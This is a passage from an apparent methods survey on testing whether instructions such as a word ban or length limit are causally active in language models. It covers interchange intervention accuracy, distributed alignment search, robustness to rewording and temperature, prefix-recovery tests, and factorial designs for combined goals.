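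The score also needs a baseline, because a patch that does nothing still matches the causal model whenever the model predicts an unchanged output. If it predicts no change in 100 of the 200 swaps, such a patch scores 50%, and 85% is clearly better. If it predicts no change in 160 of them, the same patch scores 80%, which lies within even the narrowest interval in the table. Experimenters should therefore report the results separately for swaps where the causal model predicts a change. With the 50% baseline, an IIA of 85% could mean that the patch matched all 100 predictions of no change but only 70 of the 100 predictions of a change.

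The result also depends on which swaps are tested. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, removed half of the 512 units in one layer, and tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. With one method of choosing which units to remove, the two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Each figure describes a different population of swaps, so neither is the correct one. Asiaee states that his intervals make the estimate reliable but don't show whether the causal model is right.

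### Finding the variables in the network

To swap the forbidden word, an experimenter must know which activations represent it. The *alignment map* is the function that specifies which part of the network represents each variable. The simplest maps assign each variable its own group of neurons, but a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for other variables.

Geiger and colleagues show the problem with a tiny network that has to decide whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs:

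h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The swap fails only because the network spreads the first input across both neurons. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees separates the two inputs again, and the swap then works.

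*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. For the forbidden word, it would go as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Collect many pairs of base and source runs, and use the causal model to compute the correct output after each swap.
3. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix, replace the first k entries of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotate back, and let the network continue from there.
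4. Compare the network's output with the causal model's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in fitting the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A causal model with one variable for each pair reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, compared with 60% for a search through groups of neurons. A causal model whose variable was the identity of the first object stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. These figures are the best of three runs and were scored on the training data, so they overstate how well the alignments would do on new inputs.

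A perfect score can still be misleading about what the activations represent. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to test whether BERT, an older language model, represents whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a 100% match, but they could split the aligned part of the activations almost perfectly into one piece for each word. That part stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, activations that match a "limit reached" variable might store the limit and the word count, with a later layer comparing them.

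### Two conditions in a larger model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large-scale test on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers extended DAS to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs, then compared four causal models that would all solve the task perfectly.

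| Variables in the causal model | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% |
| The whole range, as a single variable | 72% |

Each figure is the best result across all the layers and token positions tested. Picking the best result inflates the figures, but the selection was the same for all four causal models, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Random rotations give baselines of about 50% for the first two causal models and about 60% for the others. At one position in layer 10, the causal model with two bounds scored 83% with the fitted rotation and 53% with a random one.

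This task resembles the running case in that one rule combines two conditions. Both conditions were also active when Alpaca answered incorrectly. On 1,000 such prompts, the two-bound model still reached an IIA of 71%, and its scores varied across layers and positions in much the same way as before. A constraint might likewise have its usual causal role in a description that violates it, which is what "active but failed" should mean under this criterion.

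### Partial matches

An IIA of about 70% could come from a causal model that is mostly right or from one that is thoroughly misleading. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, raise this problem and propose using different causal models for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network kept the three numbers separate in the first four layers and had the total by the last layer. In the layers between, a causal model that added the first two numbers first did better than models that used other partial sums, but none of these models fitted every input.

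Their method tests each causal model on swaps between all pairs of inputs, then assigns it the inputs where it does well. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. This model always scores 100%, because swapping the final answer changes the output, so its score is no evidence of how the network computed the answer. The *strength* of a combined explanation is the share of inputs that don't need the trivial model. On a second task, with 64 true-or-false expressions, Pîslar and colleagues required a perfect match. Single causal models covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

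The method chooses inputs by looking at which swaps succeeded, so part of the improvement comes from the selection. This kind of explanation needs a rule, set in advance, for assigning inputs to causal models, and new inputs to test it on.

In the running case, it helps to break the average down, because an IIA of 85% is compatible with different patterns of failure. The 170 matches might consist of 98 out of 100 swaps of the forbidden word and 72 out of 100 swaps of the limit, in which case the experimenter has probably found the ban and only partly found the limit. If the failures fell mainly on prompts that ban proper names, the network might handle those bans differently.

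### From one-word answers to whole descriptions

All these networks gave a single short answer, such as "yes", "orange" or a sum. Pola and Balasubramanian leave longer answers to future work. The comparison is harder in several ways when the model writes a 30-word description.

If the language model samples its words, two runs can differ even without a patch. Greedy decoding removes this variation, and reusing the same random numbers reduces it. Researchers can also replace the causal model's single predicted output with the distribution of the language model's answers to a real prompt. After a patch replaces a ban on "Paris" with a ban on "Louvre", the language model should behave as it does when the prompt sets a 30-word limit and bans "Louvre". If 60% of the answers to that prompt contain "Paris", about 60% of the patched answers should too. A rate of 35% would show that the patch moved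 only part of the ban's effect.

A patch may also take effect late. A change at the fifth token matters only when "Paris" becomes a likely next word, perhaps at the twentieth, and by then an attention head may have copied information about the original ban from the prompt again. Patching the instruction's own tokens in an early layer changes the information available to later tokens, but this is close to editing the prompt, so it reveals little about the network's internals. Patching the answer's tokens is more informative, but it requires the base and source runs to contain the same text, which is no longer true once they generate different words. The experimenter can avoid this problem by supplying the same partial answer in both runs and measuring the next-word probabilities at chosen points, as in the table of swaps.

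For complete answers, the experimenter can compare verifier results rather than require an exact match, because two acceptable descriptions will rarely agree word for word. After the limit changes from 30 to 12, for example, the answer should have at most 12 words. This standard is easier to meet by accident. A 10-word answer satisfies both limits, so it doesn't show which one applied. If 40% of descriptions avoid "Paris" when nothing forbids it, a patch meant to install the ban will match 40% of the time even if it has no effect. The baseline therefore has to come from the same verifier. It also helps to apply both verifiers after every swap, because exchanging the forbidden word should change how often "Paris" appears but leave answer lengths about the same.

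The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. Observing activations establishes associations between a model's behaviour and its parts. Interventions such as patching support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. An IIA of 85% is evidence of this second kind, so it doesn't show that the ban shaped a particular description. Showing that would require comparing the description with the one the model would have written without the ban, under the same random draws.

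### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of a causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

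1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm a place.
5. The network solves the task.

The reason is that an activation unique to its input can serve as a label for that input. A sufficiently complicated map can use the label to look up the output the algorithm predicts for each swap, then supply an activation that produces it. In that case, the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

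The proof covers swaps between states that real inputs produce, which are the swaps experimenters normally make. Its assumptions are mild for language models, although Sutter and colleagues note that the second and third can fail. If they hold and the model in the running case obeys the ban, some map would match it perfectly to the rule with W, L and C, and another map would match it just as well to any rival rule that gives the same outputs.

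Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks of increasing size. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The causal model's only variable was the order in which the names appear. With complex maps, even models with random weights matched it almost perfectly.

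The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to solve this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had almost perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of rotations followed the model's own accuracy more closely and came near 100% only when training was complete.

This difference supports one reply, allowing only linear maps. That rules out the lookup trick, but it assumes that networks store variables in linear form. If a network stores the ban in another form, the test will miss it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case but admit that they can't justify this formally. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that researchers need to know which variables activations can reveal, and under what assumptions.

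Linear maps can also be too flexible. The rotation matrix for Alpaca, for example, has 16.8 million entries. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to random networks and found that it could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

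Testing the map on new inputs is a more direct reply, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map fitted on some examples will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex map on sentences with names that were not in its training examples, its IIA was low. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples, though. The score of more than 80% on a random network also came from examples outside the training set, but they were drawn in the same way as those in it.

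Wu and colleagues applied stricter tests to Alpaca. They fitted the alignment for the lower bound on the price range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. For the causal model with two bounds, the IIA fell only from 86% to 83% when they put unrelated text before the instruction, and it was also 83% when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". A comparable test for the ban would fit the alignment on some forbidden words and test it on others, with the instruction reworded.

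The remaining reply is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network. Wu and colleagues did this with a randomly initialised model with the same design as Alpaca. Depending on the token, the IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 66%. They could just as easily find an alignment that made the random model answer "dog" or "give". The random model's IIA fell to 0% in every transfer test.

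A random network is a weak baseline in the running example because it produces gibberish and will hardly ever write "Paris" or end an answer at the right point. A stronger baseline would be an earlier version of the same model that writes fluently about French geography but does not yet follow bans. If a linear map fitted on some forbidden words predicts the swaps for other words in the finished model, and the same procedure fails in the earlier version, the lookup trick is no longer a plausible explanation. If the procedure works equally well in both, the match is unrelated to obeying the ban.

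## Testing whether the goal survives changes in wording, context and text so far

Under the fourth criterion, robustness to perturbation, a goal counts as active only if its effect persists when the wording, context or preceding text changes but the goal stays the same. If a ban on "Paris" works under only one exact phrasing, the model may only be reacting to that phrasing. The experimenter has to choose which changes to test, called the *perturbation set*, in advance, because almost any goal can be made to look robust or fragile by choosing milder or harsher changes.

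### Scoring robustness

For each perturbation p, the experimenter makes the same change to the prompt with the goal and to the contrast prompt, then computes the signed influence:

SI(p) = E[V with the goal, under p] − E[V in the contrast condition, under p].

A goal is robust in the worst case if the lowest SI(p) in the set reaches the threshold, and robust on average if the mean SI(p) does. In this invented example, each pair of percentages gives the pass rates with and without the goal.

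| Perturbation | 30-word limit | SI | Ban on "Paris" | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% / 96% | +0.01 | 90% / 40% | +0.50 |
| Instruction reworded | 96% / 96% | 0.00 | 84% / 40% | +0.44 |
| Instruction moved to the start | 97% / 97% | 0.00 | 80% / 40% | +0.40 |
| Extra request for plain text | 95% / 96% | −0.01 | 86% / 42% | +0.44 |
| Answer begins "The capital of France is" | 97% / 97% | 0.00 | 12% / 2% | +0.10 |
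| **Average** | | 0.00 | | +0.38 |

The model writes short descriptions even without the word limit, so it meets the limit at least 95% of the time, but the limit has no influence in any row. The ban always has some effect, though its pass rate ranges from 90% to 12%. Pass rates alone would therefore make the word limit look like the more robust goal. With a threshold of 20 points, the ban is robust on average but not in the worst case.

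Pass rates and influence also differ in real data. When Candussio and colleagues listed the forbidden words in the Taboo prompt, Gemma's compliance rose from 34.0% to 91.2%, a signed influence of +0.57. For GPT-OSS-20B without its reasoning, compliance rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, a signed influence of +0.48.

The average influence depends on the mix of perturbations, so nine trivial rewordings can hide one serious failure. The worst case depends on the harshest perturbation and is sensitive to noise. Suppose ten rewordings all have a true influence of +0.40, with pass rates of 90% and 50% in the two conditions, and the experimenter estimates each influence from 100 answers per condition. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about +0.31 by chance. The experimenter should therefore retest the worst perturbation on fresh answers before reporting it.

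### Rewording the instruction

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They kept the question and the verifier the same and changed only the sentence that set the length. These are the average results for eleven models, where N is the required number of words.

| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
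|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

The average across wordings is 32.0% and the worst case is 18.7%. All five human judges agreed that the first two sentences in the table both require exactly N words, but the models complied with the second about 12 percentage points less often, so wording that people would also misread can't explain the whole gap.

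Negative phrasing isn't the whole explanation either. In a comparison of nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when a positive sentence put the number at the end, while "Avoid using any number of words other than N" got 33.8%. For the task of producing valid JSON, a structured data format, the wording with "avoid" gave the best results, 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive wording. The worst wording therefore depends on the constraint, and a wording that wasn't tested could have scored even lower.

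These are pass rates, and no run left out the instruction, so a lower rate doesn't show that the goal stopped working. In an earlier round of the same experiment, answers missed the target by an average of 0.71 words under the plain wording and 2.96 words under "Avoid using any number of words other than N". A model with no length instruction would be unlikely to come that close. The required count was probably active under both wordings, but the models missed it more often under the second.

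Another result from Zhan and colleagues looks more like a change of goal. They told seven models to use a certain keyword exactly once. The models left the keyword out of 22.8% of answers when the instruction was worded plainly and 58.9% when it used the word "avoid". Some models may have been trying to avoid the keyword itself. A contrast run without the instruction would show whether the signed influence had become negative.

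Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter score in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They expanded each of the 541 test cases in IFEval into ten related prompts by rewording it, adding an unrelated request, or changing the task or a detail such as the word count. A model passes a case only if it passes all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases. The smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

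A score that requires a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt would be lower than its score on a single version, even if the changes had no effect. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster in certain cases. To separate the effect of the changes from random failures, an experimenter could run the original prompt ten times and count how often the model passes every time.

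### Moving the instruction, adding to it and lengthening the answer

Moving the instruction tests whether its effect depends on its position, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models follow constraints more reliably when they are at the start of a list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral follow those near the end more reliably. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent pattern across models. When *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled the order of constraints, position explained less than 0.1% of the variance in whether models followed them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions in a file of standing instructions and found no detectable effect, although the experiment could have missed a small one.

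Position can have opposite effects in different models, and averaging them can give a result near zero, so the experimenter has to test each model separately. Position within the sentence may matter more than position within the list, judging by the 18-point drop when Zhan and colleagues moved the number to the end.

Adding another request to the prompt, called a distractor, shows whether the goal keeps its effect when there is something else to attend to. Dong and colleagues used distractors such as a request to separate paragraphs with a single blank line. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 86.5% of sets with distractors and 90.4% of sets with rewordings. The distractor must not by itself make the goal easier or harder to satisfy. For example, asking for a bulleted list of museums might make "Paris" less likely even without a ban on the word.

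Asking for a longer answer gives the model more chances to break the ban. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing "Paris" with the ban and a 30% chance without it. The ban's signed influence is +0.28 for a one-sentence answer, +0.79 for ten sentences and +0.13 for a hundred, although its effect on each sentence stays the same. By the hundredth sentence, most answers contain "Paris" with or without the ban. The experimenter should therefore measure influence per sentence, or at each point where the word is likely. If that figure falls as the text gets longer, the ban is weakening.

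### Changing the sampling temperature

The *temperature* T is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose an answer can begin only with "Paris" or "A", and the ban cuts the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 30% at the normal temperature of 1.

| Temperature | "Paris" without the ban | "Paris" with the ban | Ban's signed influence |
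|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 16% | +0.83 |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | +0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | +0.35 |

The network computes the same scores for this first token in all four rows. Temperature only changes how a token is chosen from those scores, so the test measures how far the ban has pushed the score for "Paris" below those of other tokens. If the ban holds at temperature 0 but fails at 2, "Paris" may have scored only slightly lower. Later in the answer, temperature also affects the scores themselves, because a higher temperature produces stranger text, which the network then takes as input.

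### Starting the answer badly

An experimenter can also write an opening for the answer that strays from the goal, then check whether the model returns to it. For the ban, this *prefix-recovery test* has four steps.

1. Write some openings that nearly break the ban, such as "The capital of France is", and some that already break it, such as "Paris, the capital of France, is".
2. Attach each opening to the prompt with the ban and to the contrast prompt.
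3. Sample many continuations and apply the verifier only to the new text, since an answer that opens with "Paris" has already failed.
4. Compare the two pass rates for each opening.

After "The capital of France is", the model can still recover by writing "a city on the Seine". To test the word limit, the opening might stop mid-sentence after 27 words, leaving the model three words to finish.

Results are harder to interpret when the opening already breaks the constraint. If the ban works as all-or-nothing in the model, it may not suppress a second "Paris" after the first, so repeating the word doesn't show that the ban was inactive at the start. The opening might also lead the model to continue as if the ban didn't apply. If the model still uses the word less often than under the contrast prompt, that is good evidence that the ban is active, but finding no difference is only weak evidence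 that it is inactive.

Researchers have mostly used this kind of test on mathematical reasoning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions to competition problems by the small model Qwen3-4B, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples it shows, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later cut and stayed low from there on.

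*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cut off wrong solutions at every tenth of their length and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. It used only the 131 problems that every model in the comparison had both solved and failed at least once, so recovery from a wrong start was possible. A test of the ban could likewise use only subjects that the model has described at least once without the forbidden word.

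If a model's accuracy in mathematics drops sharply, it may still be aiming at the right answer but reasoning correctly from a mistake it hasn't noticed. A model can much more easily notice that it has broken a ban, so lack of ability would be a less likely explanation if it failed to recover.

### Robustness in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested robustness in a task where the best action is always known. GPT-OSS-20B saw a complete grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a target. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, the model made ten attempts on each of ten grids. The researchers computed the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and measured the share of the model's moves that lay on one. That share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on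 grids without obstacles to 66.6% on mazes.

They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the target, all of which kept the difficulty the same. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. The measured effects were small, though this doesn't prove that the performance was identical.

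This test is more informative than rewording an instruction because the correct moves change with the grid. A model that tended to move right regardless of the target would do well on some grids and badly on their mirror images. GPT-OSS-20B must have been responding to the target's position.

The model performed worse when the researchers hid squares until it came near them. It walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. The more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly and entered known dead ends. But hiding squares makes the task harder, so these failures could reflect a lack of ability, which is the problem that capability-normalised scores address.

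Objects that resembled goals also influenced the model's route, but they rarely kept it from reaching the target. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the target in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, and the model still reached the target in 98.9% of runs. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key in 67.3% of runs. A model with no preference would do so about half the time, though a habit of favouring that side of the grid could explain some of the difference.

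The researchers also used the probe that reconstructed the grid to look for the target's position inside the model. Just before the model began to reason, the probe correctly labelled about 70% of squares, and it found the target's true square between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on grid size. But it often labelled neighbouring squares as the target too. Its single best guess was, on average, less than two steps from the true square, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the grid probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of another probe, which predicted the next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Reasoning may have replaced information about the grid with information about what to do next.

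Arghal and colleagues blamed many of the model's wrong moves on a bad internal map, but their other figures weaken this explanation. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid and 86.9% on the real one. If the model had been acting on the reconstructed grid, more of its moves should have been optimal on that grid than on the real one.

The researchers suggest that choosing a single position for the target discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, more of the moves counted as optimal. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, so the score would probably rise even if the candidates were poor.

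Activation patching gave weaker evidence than the rotated and reflected grids. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the target or the model was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing every layer at once always did. But replacing every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the model uses the map that the probe found.

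### Fragile goals and blind habits

Robustness is too strict a test of whether a goal was active in one particular answer. Suppose a model obeys "without using the word Paris" but ignores "leave out the city's name". Comparing answers generated with and without the first instruction, using the same random draws, might still show that the instruction changed "Paris, on the Seine" to "A city on the Seine". That would mean the ban was active in that answer. Robustness is better evidence for a claim about the model's disposition, such as that it would avoid the word in most ordinary conversations.

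The criterion can also be too lenient, because a fixed habit can pass it. Suppose training has stopped the model from ever writing "Paris". The difference from an untrained copy would then survive every rewording, distractor and awkward opening. The recipe models that learned to stop naming certain ingredients, even when asked what another cook would use, came close to this. Such a habit doesn't depend on what the user wants, so it would also keep the model from writing "Paris" when the user asked for the name of the city.

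To tell a goal from a blind habit, the experimenter has to include changes that alter what the goal requires, as rotating the grid does. For example, they could ban "Louvre" instead of "Paris" and check whether "Paris" comes back, or allow "Paris" in quotations and check whether the model uses it only there. A model that follows the instruction should change its behaviour each time. A model with only a collection of separate habits could still pass any finite list of such tests, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the list gets longer and more varied.

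### Whether behaviour is enough

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that behaviour across many contexts should come first when people attribute mental states to language models. They criticise finding a representation inside a model and checking it against a list of features of belief, desire or intention, because they consider the internal methods "too fragile" for this.

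A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in the training data. Also, some mental states differ mainly in how they respond to circumstances. For example, a person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and the difference appears when the stakes change. A probe used on a narrow set of sentences is unlikely to detect this difference.

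The same internal evidence can also support opposite interpretations. When Claude planned a rhyming couplet, a rhyme word it didn't choose still influenced the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model was not committed to its plan the way a person with an intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B open while carrying out plan A.

Friedman and Duede propose varying a model's training, prompts, tools and conversation history, and using *severe tests*, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. For example, the opening "The capital of France is" can severely test whether a ban on the word "Paris" is active. If 98% of continuations contain "Paris" without the ban and hardly any do with it, an inactive ban would explain the difference very poorly. Friedman and Duede still see a use for internal methods,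 and they set aside whether models really have mental states. They also accept that success in one context may not carry over to another.

The grid-world results give their position some support, since the behavioural findings were clearer than the probe findings. But Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is insufficient, because a model that misreads the grid can make the same wrong move as one that isn't seeking the target.

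Behavioural tests can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs. For example, two systems might never write "Paris" when the prompt forbids it. In one, the network retrieves the ban and lowers the word's probability. In the other, the network ignores the ban, but separate software reads the prompt and blocks the word. Both systems respond correctly when the ban changes to "Louvre", and both pass the test with the awkward opening. An experimenter could tell them apart by inspecting the network's probabilities before any software changes them.

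Friedman and Duede could answer that a difference with no effect on behaviour doesn't matter for practical questions, such as when to trust a model. That is reasonable for the contexts already tested. But the two systems would behave differently if someone removed the blocking software, or wrote the ban in a language the software couldn't read. An experimenter could predict those failures by looking inside the systems, but would otherwise have to think of testing for them.

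## Testing several goals at the same time

The tests so far take one goal at a time. The prompt about the French capital sets two constraints, and each can change how well the model meets the other. For example, avoiding "Paris" tends to take extra words, which makes a 30-word limit harder to keep. Even if the ban and the limit each work alone, an experimenter must check that each works when the other is in the prompt, and that both work in the same answer.

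### Running every combination

A *factorial design* tests every combination of the goals. Two goals need four prompts: one with neither goal, one with each goal alone, and one with both. The experimenter applies both verifiers to every answer, even if its prompt didn't mention the goal being checked. These are invented pass rates for a model that tends to write long descriptions.

| Goals in the prompt | At most 30 words | Without "Paris" |
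|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Limit alone | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Ban alone | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The limit's signed influence is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 when the ban is absent and 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 when it is present. The change, −0.25, is the *interaction*. The ban's influence also falls, from 0.65 to 0.45, when the limit is present. With a threshold of 0.20, each goal still counts as active when the other is present.

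Five points of the 30-point drop from 0.90 to 0.60 have nothing to do with the limit, because the ban makes descriptions longer even without the limit. Finding this requires a run with the ban alone, since comparing only 0.90 with 0.60 would attribute the whole drop to the ban interfering with the limit.

When a prompt omits a goal, it should include that goal's neutral replacement phrase instead. The order of the two instructions should also vary, in case the model follows the later one more often. Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single influence, because it combines the errors of four pass rates. The 95% interval around −0.25 extends about 0.06 either way with 500 answers per condition, and about 0.13 with 100.

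The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose a goal raises its pass rate from 2% to 20% without a second goal, and from 40% to 80% with it. Adding the second goal more than doubles the first goal's influence in percentage points, from 18 to 40, but roughly halves its effect on the odds of passing, from multiplying them by about 12 to multiplying them by 6. The experimenter should therefore fix the scale along with the threshold.

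With k goals, the full design has 2^k conditions, which is 8 for three goals, 256 for eight and 4,096 for twelve. An experimenter who can't run them all should start with these:

1. The prompt with no goals, and the prompt with all of them.
2. Each goal alone, to show that the model can follow it.
3. All the goals except one, leaving out each in turn. This gives each goal's influence in the presence of all the others.
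4. Any pair that might interact, both alone and removed together from the full prompt, since one goal can hide the other's effect, as the nickname rule hid the ban's.

For k goals, the first three steps take 2k + 2 conditions, or 18 for eight goals. A standard statistical design that tests 64 of the 256 possible combinations of eight goals can also estimate every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more goals are negligible.

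### Why two pass rates are not enough

Suppose that, with both goals in the prompt, half the answers satisfy A and half satisfy B. Very different behaviour could produce these rates.

| | Both satisfied | Only A | Only B | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model alternates** | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | −1 |
| **The goals succeed independently** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| **The goals succeed together** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | +1 |

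The correlation is

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the separate pass rates and p_AB is the share of answers that pass both verifiers. In the first row, φ = (0 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −1. An experimenter who reports only the separate rates can't distinguish a model that never meets both goals from one that meets both half the time.

Higher pass rates leave less doubt that some answers satisfy both goals, because p_AB can't be lower than p_A + p_B − 1. In the example with the limit and the ban, the rates of 0.60 and 0.85 mean that at least 45% of answers satisfy both. But some of those answers may satisfy one of the goals by accident. Treating "passes both" as a third verifier and applying it in all four conditions addresses this problem.

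The correlation can also be misleading. If a model always satisfies both goals for famous cities and neither for obscure ones, the correlation over all the answers is +1, even though neither goal helps the other. Sampling many answers to each prompt and computing the correlation within each prompt removes this effect.

### Two tasks in one prompt

Language models can alternate in this way because of how they treat an ambiguous prompt. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed different tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming its continent. Each prompt contained 20 examples of each task, in random order, followed by a new case. They then measured the probability the models assigned to each task's correct answer.

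They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four mixtures of tasks. Every model gave a non-negligible probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks in each mixture. One prompt mixed sums answered in digits with sums answered in English, French or Spanish words, then asked for 91 + 83. Llama-3 gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 52% and each of the others between 11% and 22%. Xiong and colleagues call this *task superposition* and describe it roughly as a weighted sum:

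P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(task | prompt) × P(output | task, prompt).

A model can split its probability between two tasks without being trained on prompts that mix them. A small GPT-2 model learned to copy a character from a fixed position in a string, and each training prompt used only one position. When half the examples in a test prompt copied the second character and half copied the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

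They also studied *task vectors*, activations that encode the task shown by the examples. Patching a task vector into another prompt can make the model perform that task. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those from single-task prompts. Patching in a blend, λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, made the answers to both tasks likely. But the blend gave more probability to irrelevant answers than a real mixed prompt did, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending the vectors is enough to produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

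Asked about Kenya after examples that mix capitals and continents, the model may give both "Nairobi" and "Africa" a high probability, but a sampled answer contains only one of them. Both tasks influence the first token's probabilities, but the researchers report that models tend to settle on one task after that token. Giving both answers a high probability is therefore different from holding both goals at once, since the model may just be uncertain which task the user wants.

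The factorial design can test whether a model is choosing one goal per answer. If it were, its answers to the full prompt would be a mixture of the answers it writes under the limit alone and under the ban alone. In the invented example, 65% of the mixture would have to be limit-only answers to reach a 60% pass rate on the limit, and the mixture would then satisfy the ban only 59% of the time. The actual rate is 85%, so the model cannot be following just one instruction in each answer and ignoring the other.

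### Two goals at one token

An answer that satisfies both goals doesn't show that they were active over the same stretch of text. To test for overlap, the experimenter appends the same partial answer to each of the four prompts and compares the next-token probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "A city on the Seine, known for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and its cafés." The model can end the answer, begin a new sentence with "Paris", or begin it with another word. The probabilities are again invented.

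| Goals in the prompt | End of answer | "Paris" | Another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Limit alone | 70% | 10% | 20% |
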